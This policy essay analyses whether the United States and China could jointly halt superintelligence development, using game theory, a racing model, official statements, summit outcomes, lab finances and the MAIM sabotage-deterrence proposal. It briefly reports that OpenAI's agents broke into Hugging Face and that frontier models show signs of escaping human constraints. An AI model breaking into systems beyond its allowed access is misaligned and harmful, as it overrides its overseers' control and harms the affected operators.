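Even a prisoner's dilemma can allow cooperation if it goes on long enough. Suppose the countries receive the scores in the first table every year. A country that cheats gains one extra point a year until its rival notices and starts racing too, after which it loses two points a year compared with mutual restraint. If the rival notices after six months, the cheat gains half a point and loses it over the next three months. Cold War arms control worked partly on this principle. The principle fails if a country can cheat and win permanently before anyone notices, which is what people fear from recursive self-improvement.

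Companies in the same country have an easier problem, because their government can change the scores. If it fines them enough for racing, the first table becomes one where everybody holds back. Two countries have no government above them, so they have to change the scores themselves, through inspections, trade or threats.

### How careful would the racers be?

Both tables treat racing as all or nothing, but a developer can also choose how much care to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds AI first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A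 team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes the team's AI more likely to fail, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. As n grows, each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry that its AI would fail.

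If every team's skill is public, the best team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. The chances of disaster in this table come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ set to 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
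| Bitter rivals (e = 1), skills unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Bitter rivals, skills public | 67% | 83% |
| Milder rivals (e = 0.5), skills unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Milder rivals, skills public | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely in every row of the table. However, extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows its own skill or any other team's.

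This is a problem for proposals to put outside evaluators inside every lab, because the evaluators could tell each lab how close its rivals are. But labs already publish their benchmark scores, so even without evaluators, frontier developers are closer to the case in the model where teams know each other's capabilities. The teams in the model also can't make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust, joint projects and agreements could move teams away from racing. An agreement needs some information to work, but inspectors could reduce the harm by reporting only whether a lab is over the agreed limit.

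The percentages come from a deliberately simple model and aren't forecasts. Its finding about enmity is probably the most useful one for governments. When two teams know each other's skills, halving the enmity between them cuts the risk from 67% to 42%, even if neither team promises to stop.

### What China says

China has no national law devoted to AI. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, says the agency also plans safety standards that run from development to deployment, but found no timetable. A country could use such standards to enforce a limit on its own labs, but nothing in the announcement suggests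 that China intends to do so.

Thirteen days later, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan argues that no country can manage such risks alone. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

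The warning describes the danger that turns the first game into the second. If a government believed the warning, it would have a selfish reason to want a joint halt. But Qing Yuan doesn't ask anyone to slow down. A follow-up on the journal's website, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair global AI governance system together"), proposes safety red lines and calls for AI to stay under human control at all times. It also calls for room for industry to experiment, and proposes that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

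Other Chinese commentary openly opposes stopping. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the same website published Zhong Yan's (2026) column *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). The column argues that the answer is to govern AI faster, never to refuse to develop it, and treats the break-in as an example of what happens when the United States leaves AI to the market.

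Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI in its latest safety framework. But Thorbecke adds that Beijing has dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. That suspicion is reasonable, because a freeze would preserve America's lead. Qing Yuan complains that certain countries (plainly meaning the United States) have repeatedly imposed export controls, and blames this for the lack of trust that blocks joint work on military AI and risk assessment.

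### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Chinese companies compete to build the best models. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance", 2026) says the gap with America keeps narrowing, and gives as examples three Chinese labs that publish their models' weights and charge a fraction of what American rivals do. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC in November that he thought China was "probably many years behind" on chips.

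People who follow China closely disagree about what its labs are competing for. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, finds no Chinese equivalent of the long essays American lab leaders write about losing control of AI, and concludes that China "pragmatically ships". The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports him, because its main targets are for adoption. AI devices and agents are meant to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Some Chinese scholars doubt that AI is worth much to the wider economy. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an article by Jiang Yuhao, who argues that productivity gains have hardly spread beyond software companies and data centres.

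Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that his company was aiming for superintelligence. According to jacquesthibs, the lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, and he expects this could change quickly.

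Both sides may be right, since the government can want factories full of useful robots while a few companies pursue superintelligence. If so, Beijing would give up little of what it has planned by signing a ban on superintelligence that left ordinary AI alone. Amodei's claim that China would keep going is then weaker for superintelligence than for AI in general. But it isn't safe to rely on China stopping. A lab that copies every American advance within a few months could reach superintelligence shortly after the Americans, even without aiming for it. And if the Americans stopped, Chinese labs would soon have to decide for themselves whether to go further.

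The easiest way to find out whether China would stop too is for the United States to propose a joint limit with inspections in both countries. If China refused to discuss it, that would be much better evidence for Amodei's view than anything available now.

### What the United States says

The White House is more openly opposed to stopping than Beijing is. On September 26, President Trump told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to fears about global warming, which he considers a hoax, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also rejected working with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

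The American government may therefore be the confident one that starts the race. Trump's reasoning also conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team with a big lead has the most room to be careful. If America is "leading China by a lot", as Trump says, it could slow down for a while and still be ahead.

Trump's officials treat the American lead in AI as protection. Bessent said American labs must keep it because it is the best defence against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models. On November 16, the day Qiushi's website posted the essay on human survival, the Commerce Department again tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

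A presidential order of September 29 told federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it. So when Trump talks about winning superintelligence, he may mean little more than having the best AI industry. That leaves some room for an agreement, because a president could ban AI that nobody can control and still claim to have won in the rest of AI.

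Congress is divided. In September, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, and 40 other representatives called on Trump to lead international efforts on AI safety and governance, Giella reports. They make up less than a tenth of the House. A bill by a Democrat and a Republican, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their systems in an emergency. The bill is much weaker than a ban, but a country would need that ability to join a halt. The Democrats won Congress in the November midterms, so the next Congress may be more willing to act. Trump could still veto its bills, and ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate.

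#### What voters want

American voters are more cautious than their president. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. AP-NORC, a polling centre that doesn't campaign on AI, reported in October 2026 that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

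The first two polls come from groups that want AI restrained, and the 64% combines people who would wait with people who would never allow it. The pollsters didn't tell people in either poll that a halt might have downsides for them or that China might carry on. The results are therefore good evidence that a president who negotiated a slowdown would start with public support, but they don't show how long it would last. Few voters choose a president because of AI, and Trump has so far suffered little politically for ignoring public opinion on it.

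### The talks so far

The two governments are talking, even though neither has offered to slow down.

| 2026 | What they agreed |
|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To hold further talks between governments on AI |
| September, Washington | A channel for handling AI incidents, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November |
| November, Shenzhen | To keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and to work on "joint guardrails" |

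The Wire China reported that the agenda for May covered unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and misuse of open-source tools by groups other than governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported the plan for the dialogue in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the September summit brought no major breakthrough but was useful because it set up working groups. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warn that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

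In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump again opposed global rules for AI, while Xi Jinping asked for coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day, Trump spoke of joint guardrails. He seems to object more to global rules that bind America than to a deal with one rival, which is also easier to negotiate. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

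None of these agreements limits what anyone may train. The promise about military decisions is also a small concession, because no general wants to hand a major operation over to a machine, and compliance would be hard to check. Still, Nicholas Burns, a former US ambassador to China, compares the talks to those between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis (CFR's *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*). Those talks also began with small steps, producing a hotline and a treaty against most nuclear tests within a year of the crisis. But the two governments took almost ten years to agree on a first cap on missiles, even though the crisis had frightened them both. Talks about AI would have to go faster, or follow a more frightening event than the Hugging Face break-in.

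### What it would cost a company to stop

Amodei, Altman and Musk all said in September that AI development should slow down. If they meant it, the leading labs are in an assurance game, in which each would hold back if the others did. The Associated Press observed that the labs could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that competition and the prospect of record share sales push them to keep going. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before dealing with safety. OpenAI's pause in September supports that claim, though it was short.

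A long pause would be much harder because the companies have committed to spend so much. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2 securities filing reported by Fortune. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web, though that total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI.

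Anthropic can afford its commitments only if it keeps growing. If they fall evenly over ten years, which is a guess, it would owe about $90 billion a year, but its revenue is running at $68 billion a year. Another quarter of growth like the last one (about 47%) would raise that to $100 billion, enough to cover the commitments. If Anthropic alone stopped improving its models, customers would start moving to better ones within months, and it would still owe the money.

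A halt that covered every lab would be less painful. They could keep using their chips to run existing models for customers, no rival would have a better model, and the labs would save what they now spend on training. But they would lose the growth investors expect from smarter AI, and cheap open-weight models would soon catch up if the halt didn't cover their developers. Companies with so much at stake would probably lobby against the halt even if they all preferred it to a disaster. The big technology companies could withstand it better than Anthropic or OpenAI because they can rent their data centres to ordinary businesses.

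Investors may object less to safety delays than people assume. Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed its next model by six weeks to improve security. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggests in the ABC News article that people could judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they run on time and don't crash. Airlines compete fiercely on price, but regulators ground any airline's unsafe planes, so no airline loses customers by being the only careful one.

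These commitments are strong evidence for the single-actor claim. They are weaker evidence for the practical claim, because a rule that applied to all competitors would remove the main drawback of stopping, which is losing customers to a rival. The commitments grow every quarter, so a government that wants a halt would find it cheaper to arrange one before the companies sign the next trillion dollars of contracts.

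### Threats instead of trust

A country can also try to stop a rival without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for domination, and that the threat of sabotage will deter such projects. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI and is now at Meta.

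They reason that a state racing for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of its AI, everyone is at risk. If it keeps control, it may be able to find hidden missile submarines, shoot down its rivals' missiles or cripple their infrastructure, leaving them at its mercy. Rivals therefore have good reason to act first. They could secretly sabotage a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb it. Governments have considered such attacks before, as when the United States thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

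The threat changes the scores in the first table. A country that races alone scores 4 if it succeeds, but suppose it scores 0 if its rival wrecks the project. Racing alone is then worth less than mutual restraint if sabotage has more than a one-in-four chance of working. Neither side has to trust the other or believe that AI is dangerous. That gives the threat an advantage over an appeal to shared fear with a government like Trump's, which sees no danger but fears a rival's victory.

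Hendrycks and colleagues claimed in March 2025 that MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers. If it did, it has deterred very little, because frontier labs in both countries have sped up since then. A defender could answer that nobody has yet made an open bid for domination, but that shows how hard it is to say what would count as one. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A state relying on MAIM must strike first, after deciding from its spies' reports that a rival's next training run could give it dominance. The threat is useless if the state waits too long, but it may start a war over a training run that posed no such danger if it acts too early.

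*Against racing to AGI* (July 2025) treats deterrence as promising but argues that sabotage would slow AI down without stopping it for good, and could lead to military escalation. It also argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. This last problem has become more pressing because AI is now very good at finding and repairing software flaws. A data centre that uses the best models to defend itself may soon be too hard to hack. To set back a rival's project, a country would then have to launch an attack that kills people instead of one that destroys a few weeks' work.

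Delay is still worth having, and mutual threats would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds them up. To keep the threats stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to each provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see into them. This access is also the hardest part of a treaty. If two governments had already opened their data centres to make their threats safer, they would have let in most of the inspectors they need for a halt.
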